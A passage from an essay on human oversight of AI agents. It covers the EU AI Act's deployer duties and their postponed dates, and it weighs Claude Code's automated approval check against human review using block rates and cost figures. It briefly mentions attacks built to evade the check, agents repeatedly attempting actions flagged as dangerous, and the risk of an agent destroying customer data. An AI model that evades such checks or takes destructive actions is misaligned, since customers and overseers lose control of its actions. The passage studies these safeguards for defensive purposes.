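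The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' own duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and generally keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

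Neither article applies yet. They were due to cover Annex III systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027. It also set 2 August 2028 as the date for Annex I systems. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

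The two articles don't mention reviewers' pay, speed targets or reporting lines, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Sterz and colleagues note that the law has little equivalent to their condition of fitting intentions. A company could appoint a trained reviewer, give them full power to override the system, and then send them 1,000 cases a week. Someone might argue that this denies the reviewer the "necessary support", but regulators and courts haven't yet settled what that support must include.

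Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border work. Separate verification is important because a second person who has seen the first one's answer may add very little.

### Should people approve routine actions at all?

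Anthropic responded to careless approval by letting its automated check, auto mode, do most of the approving. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps.

The case for relying on an automated check is strong if the alternative is the approval people actually give. In Anthropic's coding study, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, and requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised that only to 89.6%. The automated check also frees people to do other work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

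Green's scepticism about human oversight supports part of this case. He would let an algorithm make most decisions alone when they need little discretion and rigorous, open tests have shown that the algorithm is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make decisions worse. Approving yet another harmless file edit needs little discretion, but much of the evidence for auto mode comes from the company that sells it.

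Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, helped test the check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were designed to defeat the check, so the rate for ordinary work could be quite different.

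The main objection is that the automated check also misses faults, and some of them will be expensive. If it screens the 1,000 weekly requests and misses 11% of faults, as it did in the coding study, the misses among the 200 most consequential requests would cost $2,530 a week on average. Ten hours of human review costs $600, so it would pay for itself if the reviewer caught at least 24% of the faults the check missed. Anthropic's testers caught 5% (6 of 116). A reviewer with time, authority and a reason to look might do much better, but nobody has tested this.

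Reviewing actions that have already passed a good check is also unusually dull. The reviewer would encounter a real fault among the 200 only about once every nine weeks, so almost all of their practice would have to come from planted faults. The faults the check missed might also be the hardest to see.

Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is a sensible precaution, but the person now has to judge an agent that keeps attempting actions flagged as dangerous, and may not have followed its work for hours.

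An automated check avoids reviewer fatigue, but whoever chooses its blocking threshold still has incentives. Anthropic benefits when customers get more done, and it advertises that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. A check that constantly interrupted them would sell badly. Anthropic would also suffer if its agent destroyed a customer's data, so it has reasons to be both lenient and careful. Customers have some control over the balance because they can add rules for actions that auto mode must never allow.

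Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. Some of its customers do. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, switches to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.

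Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article. Both engineers decide for themselves when to switch, but a programmer in a hurry might not bother, or might not realise that the branches are on a shared server. Deciding in advance is safer. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A similar rule could require a person to approve every deletion on a shared server.
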